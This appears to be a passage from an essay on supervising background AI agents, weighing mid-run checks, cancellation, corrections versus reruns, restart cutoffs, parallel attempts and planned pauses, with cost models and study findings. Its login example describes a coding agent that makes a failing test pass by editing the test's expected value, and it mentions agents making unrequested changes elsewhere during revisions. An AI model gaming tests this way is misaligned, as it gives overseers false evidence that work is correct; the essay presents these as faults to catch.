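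The last premise is most reliable for tools that only read data. It fails for an agent that can write to a shared system, like the one that left a test database half renamed. With such an agent, the harm from finding a mistake late has little to do with review time.

### What a check is worth

In an invented example, a run takes 60 minutes and has a 30% chance of going off course. The user can spend 4 minutes checking it at minute 20, when she would detect half the bad runs. Unless she finds a problem then, she spends 15 minutes reviewing the finished result and always judges it correctly.

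The check catches 15% of all runs (0.3 × 0.5). Each catch saves her 15 minutes of review, which averages 2.25 minutes per run. The check takes 4 minutes, so she loses 1.75 minutes of attention per run. However, each bad run she stops at minute 20 would have continued for another 40 minutes, so checking also saves an average of 6 minutes of elapsed time per run, or slightly less if the agent keeps working while she reads.

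In general, the check repays her attention only if

chance of going off course × share caught × review time > time to check.

With these numbers, the chance of going off course would have to exceed 4 / (0.5 × 15), or about 53%. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the case | Review time saved on average | Break-even chance of going off course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 minutes | 53% |
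| Review takes 8 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 100% |
| Review takes 30 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 27% |
| Review takes 60 minutes | 9 minutes | 13% |
| Check takes 1 minute | 2.25 minutes | 13% |
| Check catches a third of bad runs | 1.5 minutes | 80% |

If a review takes 8 minutes or less, a 4-minute check can't save the user more attention than it takes, however likely the run is to fail. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies took about four to nine minutes to judge a result, which is near or below that limit. A serious review of a research report takes longer. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of checking tools on a data-driven article and reached an average of six verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about 4 minutes per claim. At that pace, and with the other numbers unchanged, the check starts to save more attention than it takes once the user intends to verify seven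 claims.

The review time in the formula is the time needed to reject a bad result, which may be much shorter than the average review time. If she can tell from the title that a report covers the wrong election, the check has saved her almost no reviewing.

False alarms reduce the saving in elapsed time. If the user wrongly cancels 5% of good runs, she loses the first 20 minutes of 3.5% of all runs, an average of 0.7 minutes per run. The saving falls from 6 minutes to 5.3. The task takes about as much of her attention as before, since she reviews the rerun instead of the original.

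Imperfect reviews can reverse the answer. Suppose she misses 11 in 24 bad results, as the Magentic-UI participants did, and each missed result takes an hour to repair later. A bad run that finishes then takes 42.5 minutes of her time on average (15 + 11/24 × 60), and the check saves 6.4 minutes, which is more than it takes. This assumes the check catches subtle and obvious errors equally often. If it catches only the errors she would have recognised at the end, the saving falls back to 2.25 minutes.

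### Metered prices and deadlines

On a flat subscription, an extra 40 minutes of agent time costs the user nothing until she reaches a usage limit. If she pays by use, the check also saves money. If her time is worth $60 an hour, the check costs a net $1.75 of her attention. The 5.3 minutes of running time it saves would cover that only if the agent cost at least 33 cents a minute, or about $20 for the full hour.

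Short repairs cost far less than $20. Even with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is more expensive than GPT-5.6 Luna, figures from Liang and colleagues imply about 67 cents per run on the same set of problems. Larger changes can come closer. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. At that rate, a change of about 740 lines would cost $20, although these were interactive sessions that usually had several turns.

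In many cases, a deadline matters more than price. Suppose the result is due 100 minutes after launch. Without a check, the user finds out about a bad run at minute 75, too late for another, so she has a 70% chance of a good result. With the check, she can cancel at minute 24, start again, and have the new result at minute 84, with 16 minutes left to review it. If the rerun also has a 30% chance of going wrong, her overall chance rises to about 79%, even with the false alarms, and most people would give up four minutes for that improvement.

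### When software does the checking

Companies that run many agents face the same calculation in dollars. Liang and colleagues show that stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if

*g* > *m* + *r*,

where *g* is the share of running costs avoided, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and *r* is the share of good runs stopped by mistake.

Replaying completed runs showed when each monitor would have stopped them. Large general-purpose models were often too expensive to use as monitors. Claude Opus 5 would have avoided 16.0% of the running costs on one set of tasks, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs. On a set of 425 runs that cost $28.44, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20.

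Their own monitor, a group of small models trained on past successes and failures, checked the same 425 runs for $0.44. It caught only 5.0% of the failures but kept 99.0% of the successes, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On a harder set, it caught 43.5% of failures but also stopped 27.8% of good runs, though the researchers had set its threshold to allow 5%. The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%, a saving that is worth the lost runs to a company with thousands of tasks but not to a user who needs a particular result by the afternoon.

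No general-purpose model caught more than a third of the failures on any set of tasks, so the invented user, who catches half with few false alarms, may be unusually good at spotting them. But the models saw only the agent's last three steps, while she can read the whole log and knows what she meant to ask for. Neither she nor the models can see some early signs of failure. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure from the first round of an agent's work, but only by reading the internal activity of the agent's model.

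The savings also depend heavily on a few long runs. In an audit of eight failing runs that the small monitor had correctly stopped, three accounted for 65.8% of the avoided cost. *BAGEN* (2026) found almost no savings on one set of search tasks, because the runs usually ended before the agent's own forecast of failure could stop them. A user with ten runs should probably ignore the short ones and check any that has gone on unusually long.

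Stopping a bad run also helps less if the next one will fail too. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) pairs early stopping with a restart that can reuse some of the first run's progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that this approach used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same paper examines how much of a monitor's apparent success at predicting failure comes from recognising difficult tasks rather than bad runs. If a monitor only recognises difficult tasks, its alarm gives the user little reason to expect a second attempt to go better.

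### Whether users reason this way

Some users seem to reason like this, at least informally. One forum member, for example, advised others to let unwanted Codex tasks run. Developers in SWE-chat mostly corrected finished work instead of interrupting the agent, which fits the argument, but their turns were so short that they had little to gain from interrupting. Closed pull requests show that people often discard finished work, but not that anyone had doubts during the run and chose to let it finish.

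In interviews by Pu and colleagues, however, most people kept watching their agents to catch errors, even though it frequently felt like wasted time. They couldn't predict how long a run would take, so they could hardly have calculated how much a check would save.

Long waits could make people reluctant to give up on a run, but the evidence from AI tools is indirect. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. Visitors gave slower answers no detectable extra credit, and doubling the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Waiting seems to have driven some people away rather than made them more committed, though chatbot waits are much shorter than background runs.

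People who let agents write most of their code sometimes keep retrying and sometimes give up. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of informal accounts, classed 13% of 132 reported experiences as struggles with prompts, some of which took dozens or hundreds of attempts. Another 11% ended in broken code or abandonment. A user on her fortieth attempt may be continuing because of the effort she has already spent, or because she has good reason to think the next attempt will work.

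### Sunk costs and the last ten minutes

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to be more likely to continue something after putting money, effort or time into it. Reluctance to cancel a run in its later stages can look like this effect but still be sensible, because less of the run remains.

In the invented case, suppose the user suspects the run has gone wrong and must decide whether to cancel it without another check. Cancelling means a new 60-minute run and a 15-minute review. Finishing means the remaining minutes and a review, plus another 75 minutes if the result is bad. If the rerun always succeeds, finishing is quicker on average when the chance of a bad result is below *t*/75, where *t* is the minutes already elapsed. That threshold is 27% at minute 20 and 67% at minute 50, so an unbiased user who puts the chance between those two figures would cancel the run at minute 20 but let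 it finish at minute 50.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents the bias as an extra penalty for quitting, equal to a constant λ times everything already spent. If λ is 0.2, cancelling at minute 50 feels like losing another 10 minutes, so the user lets the run finish unless the chance of a bad result exceeds 80%. Without the bias, the threshold would be 67%.

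Older research found such gaps mainly for money. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2011) describes an experiment by Arkes and Blumer in which theatregoers who got the smallest discount on a season ticket attended the most plays. Evidence on time is mixed. Navarro and Fantino found an effect when people were responsible for the time they had spent, but Soman argued that time has no such effect, and Otto could not replicate earlier results for effort and time.

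Herrmann and colleagues also analysed about 7,000 online auctions that charged a fee for each bid. People who had spent more on fees were more likely to make an irrational decision. Past investment had about half as much influence on those who had let a simple automated agent bid for them, perhaps because they had put in less time and effort. Bidders presumably chose whether to use the agent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the difference in time and effort is the explanation, a user who left her agent alone for 50 minutes should find it easier to discard the result than one who watched it work.

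A user could also ask a language model whether to continue. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect under any condition, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But each test stated that continuing had poor prospects, and a user with a doubtful run doesn't know whether that is true of the run.

An experiment to test whether users themselves have this bias would need to vary only the time already spent. Some users could wait ten minutes and others, because of a slow server, 50. The experiment could then tell everyone that ten minutes remain and that a fresh run would take 20. If those who had waited longer cancelled less often, the remaining time could not explain the difference.

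## Rewriting the prompt and rerunning, or asking for corrections

A user who finds a fault in a finished result can send a correction or rerun the task. After a correction, the agent still has the sources it found and its earlier reasoning, including any mistakes in them. A rerun starts without these, and because a language model's output is partly random, it may go differently even with the same prompt. Rewriting the prompt before the rerun helps if the original instructions caused the fault.

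A coding agent's mistakes can remain in the files as well as in the conversation. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, distinguish a clean restart, which returns the project to its original state, from a context reset, which clears the conversation but keeps the agent's edits. In a small test, they reset the context of agents whose runs had broken off, kept the files and supplied a summary of their state, but the agents did not complete more tasks as a result. Opening a new conversation on the old branch is only part of a rerun, because the agent's edits are still there.

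### One report and one code change, repaired both ways

Suppose the user who asked about heat pumps for her old stone house gets a report that assumes she will insulate the outside walls. The house is a protected building, so she can't, but she never mentioned this. The sections on grants and noise are good.

She could write back that external insulation isn't allowed and ask for new recommendations. The agent already has its sources, so it finishes the revision in only a few minutes and picks a more powerful pump. But the table of running costs still uses the heat demand of an insulated house, and the agent has cut half the section on grants for no obvious reason. She will notice these faults only if she rereads the parts she didn't ask it to change.

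If she reruns the old prompt instead, the agent may find different sources, but it still has no way to find out that the house is protected, so it will probably make the same assumption. If she adds this fact to the prompt, the agent can calculate the running costs from the right heat demand. But she loses the good section on grants unless she pastes it into the new prompt, and she has to check a whole new report.

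The failing login test can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it fails because sessions expire an hour early, and the agent makes it pass by changing the expected time in the test. The user asks the agent to restore the test and correct the expiry calculation, then checks the few changed lines. Asking for a correction is clearly better than rerunning here, because she can say what is wrong and a line-by-line comparison shows whether the agent changed anything else. A rerun with the old prompt might change the test again, and a rewritten prompt would take longer to type than the correction.

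But if the agent has rebuilt the login system across 14 files based on a wrong idea of how sessions work, each correction may leave some of the old design behind. Rerunning on a clean branch with a prompt that explains sessions properly would probably be quicker.

### Instructions spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, give users a reason to start again. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and summarising documents, and cut each one into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models did 39% worse on average this way than when they received the whole instruction at once.

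Cutting up the instructions did little harm in itself. When the researchers merged the pieces into a single prompt, as a list, the models reached 95.1% of their original performance. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and build on their own wrong answers.

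Another test on four of the tasks comes close to comparing a follow-up with a rerun. After some of the spread-out conversations, the simulated user repeated every piece of the instruction in one last message. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one prompt, new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
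| Pieces spread over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces spread out, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The same list of requirements worked much better in a new conversation than at the end of an old one. The simulation ended a conversation as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the list at the end presumably came only after failures. If so, it fixed about 43% of GPT-4o's failed conversations (17.5 of 40.9 points). A new conversation would have fixed at least 78% (31.8 of 40.9 points), a minimum that assumes it also solved every task the spread-out version solved. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures are about 32% and at least 69%.

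Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the answer. They note that some Cursor users already recommend opening new conversations often. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* took a similar approach to live runs. Redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so the developer would stop it, "update my prompt and restart all over again."

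However, these tasks were short and involved no research or long coding work that a new conversation would throw away. The simulated user also held back information by design, whereas a user who corrects a finished result may have given complete instructions at the start. The effect also depends on the task. In translation, the two models tested did about as well when each turn added two more sentences as when they received the whole document at once. A follow-up that asks for a separate extra section should therefore be safer than one that changes the basis of the whole answer.

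### How much harm the agent's own replies do

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same tasks to test whether a model's earlier replies cause the trouble. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The shorter conversation doesn't explain the effect, because repeating the filler to match the original length gave almost the same result. A user who is considering a rerun already has a failure, so the success rate on failed tasks matters more to her than the average. Some of those successes may be luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest single-reply edits,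 only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

Blanking the model's earlier replies helped most when the model had to call software functions, raising the average score by 22 points out of 100. In coding tasks it lowered the average score by 13 points, perhaps because the earlier code contained useful work. This supports keeping the context when a code change is mostly sound. In conversations that had gone badly, replacing one reply at a time made no difference in 57.6% of positions, improved the outcome in 31.5% and made it worse in 10.8%. Clearing every reply removes useful ones too, but a user can't easily tell which reply to remove.

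### Newer models

The models Laban tested date from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations where a simulated user added details, corrected them or moved to a related task. In the coding tests, each new message arrived only after the agent had submitted its work, as a correction to a finished background run would.

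The table shows the share of tasks that GPT 5.5 completed.

| Task | Full instruction at once | Two details added later | Two details corrected later | Two changes of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 96% | 97% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

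Corrections lowered GPT 5.5's scores by at most four percentage points, and its software repair score rose slightly, though only by two tasks out of 50. Late additions hurt web research most, but the drop to 46% may be partly noise, since the score rose back to 57% with four more changes.

Other models struggled more. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 62% in software repair after two corrections, and to 0% after two changes of task. Tack and colleagues explain that the model easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points in software repair after all six changes.

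Restating the full request still helped. In the database test with two changes of task, it raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete prompt. The case for starting again is therefore weaker than the 2025 results suggest when a strong model needs only a simple correction, and stronger when the user has changed what she wants. None of these experiments had a real user who misdiagnosed the fault or wrote an unclear correction.

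### Revising a research report

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested follow-up requests on research reports. Five deep-research agents answered questions that had expert checklists of what a good report should cover. After each first report, a model playing the user asked for one missing point or a change of format, or told the agent to reflect and revise.

All five agents added the missing point at least 90% of the time. But their revisions also worsened between 24% and 39% of the checklist items that the first report had covered at least partly. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, this share ranged from 16% to 28% across agents. When OpenAI's agent added the missing point, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. More detailed prompts and a separate agent for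 revisions did not solve the problem.

A user who checks only the requested change would miss all this. But the results don't show that rerunning the task would have been better, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the revisions with fresh reports from an improved prompt. Part of the damage may also be ordinary variation, since two independent reports would differ in what they cover and a language model did the scoring. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may preserve more of the original report.

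### Corrections in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in code editors and command-line tools, from 1,639 public repositories. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions, so the study partly overlaps with the earlier evidence on pushback. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and recorded how each one ended. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

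| What the conversation shows | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fixed the problem after pushback | 1,376 | 8.5% |
| Developer took over | 83 | 0.5% |
| Agent corrected itself | 45 | 0.3% |
| No visible resolution | 14,614 | 90.7% |

Developers pushed back before 91.49% of the visible resolutions. The study included only problems that had drawn an objection, so this figure is weaker support for follow-ups than it seems. The sample would leave out any mistake that an agent noticed and fixed before the developer complained.

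The 8.5% figure doesn't measure how often corrections succeed. The true rate could be far higher, because satisfied developers often move on without saying anything, while dissatisfied ones have a reason to write again. A developer who gives up and starts a rerun also leaves an unresolved episode, even if the rerun works.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that starting a new session solves the problem. If one session contained an episode of this kind, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing one too, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Consecutive sessions may have different goals, and a difficult project can cause trouble in both, so these figures don't measure how well reruns work. But some faults, such as a wrong path in the project's settings, lie outside the conversation, and a rerun won't fix them. When two consecutive sessions both had trouble, a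 session with malformed commands or wrong paths was followed by another of the same kind about four times as often as expected by chance.

Rewriting the prompt may not address the most common faults. Tang and colleagues attributed 15.4% of episodes to vague or incomplete instructions and 36.5% to agents that failed to follow clear ones. In another 26.9%, the cause could not be determined. These labels are uncertain, since the model that assigned them agreed with experts on the cause only 72% of the time. If they are roughly right, a clearer prompt would have prevented only a minority of the episodes, although a rerun might still avoid an instruction-following mistake by chance.

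### What pull requests show about revision

Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests to see what happened before the merge. In 28 of them (7.7%), the agent revised its work after feedback. In another 28, a reviewer added commits, so people fixed the agent's work themselves about as often as they had the agent fix it. Another 79.1% had no visible feedback or repair, and the remaining 5.5% were unclear.

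The researchers examined revision only in merged pull requests, so their data show that a follow-up sometimes works but not how often. A request that went through five rounds of feedback and then closed without merging would not be counted as a failure. The data also leave out repairs made before a pull request opens, which may partly explain why the agent revised its work after feedback in none of the 167 merged Codex requests, compared with 13 of Copilot's 49.

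### Why usage records can't settle the choice

Users tend to send a follow-up correction when the result is nearly right and rerun the task when it is hopeless. Comparing the success rates of follow-ups and reruns therefore mostly means comparing easy repairs with difficult ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 results have faults, half of them small and half deep, and that users mostly send follow-ups for the small ones.

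| Fault | Follow-ups that work | Reruns that work |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Deep | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 76 of 110 (69%) | 49 of 90 (54%) |

Reruns work better for both kinds of fault, yet follow-ups look better overall. The bias could also go the other way, for instance if users reran tasks only when they knew exactly how to fix the prompt. Sorting the faults by size would help, but a log rarely contains everything the user noticed when choosing what to do. Reruns are also harder to trace than follow-ups, which appear in the same conversation as the fault. A rerun may start in another session, or even in another company's product, where researchers can't connect it to the fault.

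A fair test would randomly assign flawed results to either a rerun with a rewritten prompt or a request for corrections, provide the same information about the fault in both cases, and measure how much of the user's time each approach took. Laban and colleagues came close by giving models the same pieces of information in old and new conversations, but they used simulated users and did not measure review time.

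### Minutes of attention

The choice also depends on how much of the user's time each option takes. Suppose she needs 6 minutes to rewrite the prompt and 15 to review the new result, and the rerun has a 60% chance of success. Each attempt takes 21 minutes of her time. If she repeats this until a run succeeds, and the chance stays at 60%, she spends an average of 21 / 0.6 = 35 minutes per success.

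A follow-up takes 14 minutes, 2 to write and 12 to review. It breaks even with a 35-minute rerun when its chance of success is 14 / 35 = 0.40. This holds whether she would respond to a failed follow-up with another one at the same odds or with a rerun. With a rerun as the fallback, she spends 14 minutes on the follow-up and, if it fails, the 35 minutes she would have spent anyway.

| Change to the case | Attention per successful rerun | Break-even chance for a follow-up |
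|---|---|---|
| None | 35 minutes | 40% |
| She can review the follow-up in 4 minutes | 35 minutes | 17% |
| She has to review everything again, in 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 49% |
| The rerun has an 80% chance of success | 26 minutes | 53% |
| The rerun has a 30% chance of success | 70 minutes | 20% |

The choice between rerunning and asking for corrections depends heavily on review time. In the login example, she can compare the old and new code, so a follow-up is worth trying even if it may not work. A research report usually requires more rereading, because agents often damage other sections when they make a correction. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* complained that every request for a fix meant reviewing the code again, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere.

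The odds may also fall with each attempt, since a fault that survives one clear correction is probably harder to fix. If the first follow-up has a 50% chance of working and the second 30%, the best plan is to try one follow-up and rerun if it fails, which takes 31.5 minutes on average, compared with 35 for an immediate rerun and about 33 for trying both follow-ups first. These figures exclude running time, which is often shorter for a follow-up because the agent doesn't have to repeat its research.

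### Running the same prompt again

Sometimes the prompt is fine and the run goes wrong by chance. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out when to restart programs whose running time is random but whose answers are always correct. As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) explains, they proved that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to stop every attempt at the same cutoff and start again.

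Let *T* be the running time of one attempt and *F(t)* the chance that it finishes by time *t*. With a cutoff at *t*, the expected total time is

E[min(*T*, *t*)] / *F(t)*.

The top of the fraction is the average time spent on each attempt, which runs until it finishes or reaches the cutoff. Since each attempt has a chance *F(t)* of finishing, the average number of attempts is 1 / *F(t)*. In an example from *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025), a program has a 1% chance of finishing within a second. With a one-second cutoff, it takes an average of 100 attempts, and so 100 seconds.

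Now suppose that 70% of an agent's runs take 10 minutes and the rest take 120.

| Cutoff | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 22.9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 35.7 minutes |
| None | 43 minutes |

The 10-minute cutoff saves two thirds of the waiting time, because a run that hasn't finished by then would take another 110 minutes. A user who returns after half an hour still saves a good deal of time by restarting. With a nine-minute cutoff, no run would ever finish.

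When the distribution of run times is unknown, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman vary the cutoffs in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which mixes many short attempts with a few long ones. The user still has to choose the unit, such as a minute or an hour. Jain and Vedam prove that with a limited budget, no cutoff is best for every task.

The theory also requires each attempt to be a new draw from the same distribution. A company's log might show that 70% of runs take 10 minutes and 30% take 120 because some tasks are hard and take two hours every time. With a 10-minute cutoff, those tasks would never finish. Users can't distinguish this from chance variation in the log unless they have run the same task more than once.

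A faulty prompt breaks another assumption, that a finished run is a good one. For the heat pump report, *F(t)* has to be the chance of getting a *correct* report by time *t*. If the old prompt leads the agent to assume external insulation in 95% of runs, that chance is at most 5%. With 10-minute runs, the user would need at least 20 attempts on average, which means at least 200 minutes of running and 300 minutes of reviewing, compared with six minutes to rewrite the prompt. If the prompt makes success impossible, the expected time is infinite.

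Jain and Vedam calculate that restarting runs when an alarm with 90% accuracy flags them could lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how often the replacements succeed. These figures fit a case where half of all runs would fail, and the alarm stops 90% of those and 10% of the good ones. If no replacements succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points because the alarm stopped some good runs. If 80% of them succeed, it rises by 35 points.

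Their experiments had mixed results too. They replayed coding agents' attempts at 19 selected bug-fixing tasks, with restarts after 16 model calls. One model's success rate rose by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt at one task. Another model's fell by 42.29 points, because unfinished attempts did better when they continued. With so few tasks, these figures are a poor guide to other work, but they show how much a restart can lower the success rate of an agent that is slow rather than stuck.

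### Parallel attempts

A user can also launch several runs at once and keep the best, which amounts to paying for the reruns in advance. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each run independently has a probability *p* = 0.6 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84% with two runs and about 94% with three. Running them in parallel also means the user doesn't have to wait for one to fail before starting the next.

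Attempts with the same prompt are rarely independent. Suppose 20% of prompts contain a fault that ruins every run, and each run from a sound prompt succeeds 75% of the time. One run then has a 60% chance of success. The chance of at least one success rises to 75% with two runs and 79% with three, but it can't exceed 80% however many are tried. Varying the prompt between attempts or using a different company's model might help, unless the user has left the same fact out of every version.

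She also has to find the good result. If she reviews the attempts one at a time and stops at the first success, she spends an average of 25 minutes reviewing per success (15 / 0.6), the same as if she had run them one after another. If she reads all three to pick the best, she spends 45 minutes on every task. Automated tests can make comparing code much faster, but research reports rarely come with tests.

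Mistakes in reviewing reduce the benefit further. Suppose each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right and the user accepts 11 in 24 wrong results, the rate at which participants missed errors in the Magentic-UI study. If she accepts the first of three results that looks right, she gets a correct one 76% of the time, compared with 94% if she caught every error. More attempts would barely help, because she usually stops at the first or second result.

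Parallel attempts also inflate discard counts. If a user launches one run for each of 100 tasks and 60 succeed, she discards 40% of her runs. With three independent attempts per task, about 94 tasks succeed and she keeps one run for each. She discards the other 206 of 300 runs, or 69%, even though more tasks succeed. If every run opened a pull request, the extra runs would appear as closed duplicates or superseded changes, which Peralta and colleagues count as workflow causes. A discard rate per task would avoid the problem, but public records often don't show which runs attempted the same task.

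## Checks before launch and at planned pauses

The heat pump report needed a correction or a rerun because the agent didn't know the house was a protected building. Four kinds of check can reveal such a problem earlier. Standing limits and permissions set in advance what the agent may read or do. An editable plan lets the user change the agent's approach before the work starts. The agent can ask a clarifying question when it lacks something it needs. For a confirmation, the agent stops at a planned pause and continues only if the user approves the work so far.

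### Four checks on one research request

Applied to the heat pump request, the checks catch different errors.

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on sources | The agent relies on sellers' websites | It misreads a page on an allowed site |
| Edited plan | The plan leaves out noise or covers another country's grants | It depends on a fact that the plan never mentions |
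| Question from the agent | The agent doesn't know whether the walls can be insulated | It takes the insulation for granted and never asks |
| Confirmation at a pause | The agent has worked out the heat demand from figures for modern houses | It makes a mistake after the pause |

Limits still apply when the user isn't watching, but they can also cause errors. If she restricts ChatGPT's deep research to government sites and keeps the option to search the rest of the web turned off, the agent will miss noise tests published elsewhere.

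For a coding task, she can also set a stopping condition. Anthropic's *best practices* recommends giving Claude Code a pass-or-fail check, such as a set of tests. If she makes the check a session's goal, a separate evaluator repeats it after every turn, and the agent keeps working until the check passes or the agent stalls. This would catch a login repair that breaks something else, but perhaps not an agent that passes the login test by rewriting it.

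Setting permissions in advance avoids relying on users to check each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company suspects that many do so by reflex. The figure is weak evidence of that, since most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful user would approve too. Still, someone who has approved the last 50 prompts may not read the next one closely.

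Plans work best when they state the agent's assumptions. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared a free text box with editors that listed the AI's assumptions and planned actions. The text box was more flexible, but users had to word their instructions precisely. The heat pump user could easily correct a line reading "outside walls will be insulated", but a plan that listed only research topics would give her no reason to mention that the building is protected.

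### Where to place a confirmation

*When Should Users Check?*, published in October 2025, treats the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one said they would rather do the task themselves. When a result was wrong, participants usually read the record from the beginning to find the faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

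The model turns this sequence into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified all the work up to step *i* and will next look after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T(i, j)* = *c* + *P* × *T(j)* + Σ *q(m)* × [*d(m)* + *r(m)* + *T(m − 1)*].

Here *c* is the time to confirm, *P* is the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right, and *q(m)* is the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m*. If it does, the user spends *d(m)* finding and correcting it, and the agent spends *r(m)* redoing steps *m* to *j*. *T(x)* is the lowest expected time from verified step *x* to the end. The software works backwards from the last step to find the best places to pause.

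Checking early can reduce rework, because every step that builds on a mistake has to be redone. Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If she also checks after step 5, it redoes only four, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 9, the agent has to redo two steps whether or not she checked after step 5.

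The researchers tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. At 87.5% per step, an agent completes an eight-step task without a mistake only about a third of the time. Each participant did every kind of task both with the model's pauses and with a single confirmation at the end.

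With the pauses, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.54% less time. Participants spent more time confirming but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. In the survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred the intermediate confirmations and seven preferred to confirm only at the end.

The effect of the pauses depended on when the error came. They saved about 29% of the time when it came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The researchers suggest that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, which is also a reason to review a plan before launch.

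All the tasks in the time comparison contained a planted error. Participants also did one task without an error, but in only one of the two formats, so there was nothing to compare it with. If pauses in an error-free task add about 12 seconds, as they did in tasks with late errors, they save time overall only when more than a quarter of tasks go wrong (12 / (36 + 12)). The agents in the study may fail that often, but with an agent that rarely fails, the pauses would lose time overall.

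### When the user isn't at the screen

The model includes the time a user spends confirming but not the time the agent waits for her to arrive. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because participants were at the screen for tasks of about four minutes. But in the Copilot data, the median gap between the end of a turn and the next activity was 2.9 minutes. One wait of that length would be nearly five times as long as the 36 seconds the pauses saved per task.

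Pauses can save more time on longer runs. If the 13.54% reduction also applied to an hour-long run, it would save about eight minutes, and the task would still be quicker with pauses if the user kept the agent waiting for less than that in total. If she was in a two-hour meeting, the pauses would make the task much slower. She might still accept the delay to avoid reviewing a bad result, but the 81% figure isn't evidence of this, because nobody in the experiment returned from a long absence to find the agent waiting.

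### SteER's rule for pausing

*An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) describes SteER, a deep-research system that decides during the run whether a pause is worth the interruption. It splits a question into several directions and each direction into narrower ones. At each split, it can follow all the directions it has proposed, or pause and let the user choose among them and add her own. It also uses her answers to update a description of her.

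SteER pauses if

Σ (cost of branch − value of branch) > *C* × (1 + pauses so far / tolerance).

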